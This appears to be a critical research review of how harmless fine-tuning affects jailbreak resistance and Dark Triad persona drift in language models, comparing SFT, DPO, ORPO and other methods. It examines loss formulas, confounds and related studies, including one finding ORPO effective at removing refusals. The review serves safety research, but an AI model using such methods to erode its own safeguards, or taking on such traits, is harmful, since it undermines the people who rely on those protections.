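In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer and colleagues studied how harmless training affects existing refusals. They fine-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity, using 25,000 to 800,000 training tokens, then tested the models with five kinds of jailbreak, including role play and translation.

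The researchers compared SFT, DPO and ORPO with three other methods:

- Conditional fine-tuning adds a control token to each prompt, such as one that marks safe behaviour, and uses it again when the model answers.
- KL-regularised fine-tuning penalises the model for moving away from a frozen reference model.
- Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour, such as faulty logic, to some training prompts. The aim is for the model to associate the behaviour with the request and avoid it when nobody asks for it. In this study, about half the prompts carried such a request.

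After Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on 800,000 tokens of mathematics, the ORPO version had an attack success rate of 8.7% and solved 60.0% of the test problems. The inoculation prompting version had an attack success rate of 9.3% and solved 73.5%. The ORPO version's attack success rate was therefore 0.6 percentage points lower, but its accuracy was also 13.5 points lower.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that ORPO and KL regularisation limit the rise in vulnerability that SFT and DPO show at larger budgets. This pattern is less clear in the averages across all budgets. The table shows attack success in percent, with 95% margins.

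| Method | Mathematics | Engineering | Law | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5 ± 1.2 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 12.3 ± 1.9 | 12.4 ± 1.7 |
| DPO | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 10.9 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.6 ± 1.7 |
| ORPO | 6.8 ± 1.0 | 11.5 ± 1.7 | 11.9 ± 1.8 | 11.5 ± 1.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 10.1 ± 1.4 | 12.4 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 |
| Conditional fine-tuning | 9.5 ± 1.4 | 10.8 ± 1.7 | 12.3 ± 1.8 | 11.8 ± 1.8 |
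| KL-regularised | 11.5 ± 1.6 | 11.0 ± 1.7 | 12.0 ± 1.8 | 11.7 ± 1.7 |

On engineering, law and cybersecurity, all the intervals overlap. On mathematics, ORPO has the lowest attack success and SFT the second lowest, but their intervals overlap. KL regularisation has the highest attack success, although the researchers describe it as protective. Inoculation prompting also does worse than SFT.

An average over budgets can hide a difference that appears only late in training, so the table doesn't refute their conclusion, but the conclusion then depends on the few largest runs. ORPO's 8.7% at 800,000 tokens is also above its average of 6.8%. If both figures cover the same attacks, ORPO at best slowed the growth in vulnerability.

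### Whether the six methods had a fair comparison

Vennemeyer and colleagues say they held the data fixed, but DPO and ORPO also used rejected answers, some of them unsafe. These two methods therefore received some safety training that plain SFT did not. This could have helped ORPO, although DPO did not gain the same advantage. The researchers give no example of an unsafe answer to a mathematics problem, so it is hard to judge what the models learned from the pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

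The printed formulas raise another problem. The DPO loss appears as

−log σ( β [log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)] )

which has no reference model. It is the core of SimPO without length normalisation or a margin. The preference term printed for ORPO uses the same difference in log-probabilities instead of an odds ratio. The KL penalty has a minus sign, so minimising that loss would reward the model for moving away from its reference.

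These may be errors in the paper rather than in the experiments. The appendix lists the main training settings, but they don't settle the question, and the paper doesn't link to any code. If the researchers ran the DPO formula as printed, their DPO results are better evidence about a simplified SimPO than about DPO.

All the methods also shared one learning rate and one batch size. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, found that poor choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps often cause the safety loss that people attribute to fine-tuning on harmless data. In their tests, better choices reduced the rate of unsafe answers, which had been 16%. A method can therefore look less safe because the shared settings suit it badly.

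Vennemeyer and colleagues did not test over-refusal. The low success rate of attacks after ORPO training could mean that ORPO made the model better at recognising harm, made it more ready to refuse, or simply changed an already safe model less. The model's lower accuracy on mathematics fits the last explanation.

### Persona drift

Fine-tuning can also cause persona drift, a change in the personality that a model's answers express. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured it with questions about the three Dark Triad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). The score is the probability that the model gives the answer typical of the trait.

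Most changes were too small to distinguish from chance until training reached 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. At that point SFT had the largest increase, and inoculation prompting had the next largest, only slightly smaller. ORPO and KL regularisation showed no significant drift at any token budget. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed fairly stable under most methods, so the drift was not a general decline in behaviour.

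Persona drift and resistance to attack are separate outcomes. After the longest mathematics training, inoculation prompting came close to ORPO on attack success, but its persona scores drifted almost as much as those of SFT.

ORPO may again have been more stable because it changed the model less. Vennemeyer and colleagues trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) used ORPO with LoRA on two Llama-3 models specialised in medicine and finance, and their parameters stayed very close to the originals. The medical model became about 15 percentage points safer, but the finance model did not improve.

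When ORPO instead updated all the medical model's parameters, the model's share of safe answers on BeaverTails rose from 81.5% to 89.6%, and its medical score fell from 59.8 to 58.6. So ORPO's effect on a model depends partly on which parameters it can update. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) also found that persona effects in Qwen2.5-32B differed between LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the drift results may not apply to full fine-tuning.

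Nguyen and colleagues, in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, cite Thakkar and colleagues as evidence that ORPO resists persona drift. But Thakkar and colleagues measured safety and specialist knowledge, not persona. The only evidence for ORPO's resistance to drift comes from Vennemeyer and colleagues.

### What makes refusals last

Further fine-tuning can quickly remove the resistance a model gains through extra safety training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to refuse even after the opening of a harmful answer. Ordinary SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, soon undid this. A safeguard that reads the model's internal activations still produced refusals in more than 99% of such attacks after 1,000 steps of the same training. The activations still contained the information needed to recognise harm, but the model no longer used it to refuse on its own.

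The choice of safety data also affects how well refusals survive further fine-tuning. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) trained Llama 2 models on different subsets of one safety dataset and then fine-tuned them on other tasks. Refusals survived better when the safety examples were unlike the later task, with differences of up to 10.33% in the harmfulness score. Larger safety datasets also helped. Models trained with the same loss could therefore differ quite a lot in how durable their refusals are.

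*Safety Offset Learning* (2026) attributes the damage harmless data can cause to the direction of the change in behaviour, from caution towards ordinary answering. This would also help explain how general preference data can erode refusals, as it did in the OLMo 2 experiments.

The method used for later training also matters. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, found that ORPO was the most effective of six methods at removing refusals and DPO the best at restoring them, with some loss of general ability. Whether ORPO protects or removes refusals therefore depends on which answers the training data mark as chosen.

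A literature search found no test of whether refusals learned through SimPO survive later fine-tuning. Suresh and colleagues did not fine-tune their SimPO models further. A direct test would take SFT and SimPO models with similar H and B and fine-tune them on the same harmless data at several learning rates. It should compare their refusals and attack success at equal accuracy on the new task, because a model that has learned little of the task has also had little chance to lose its refusals.
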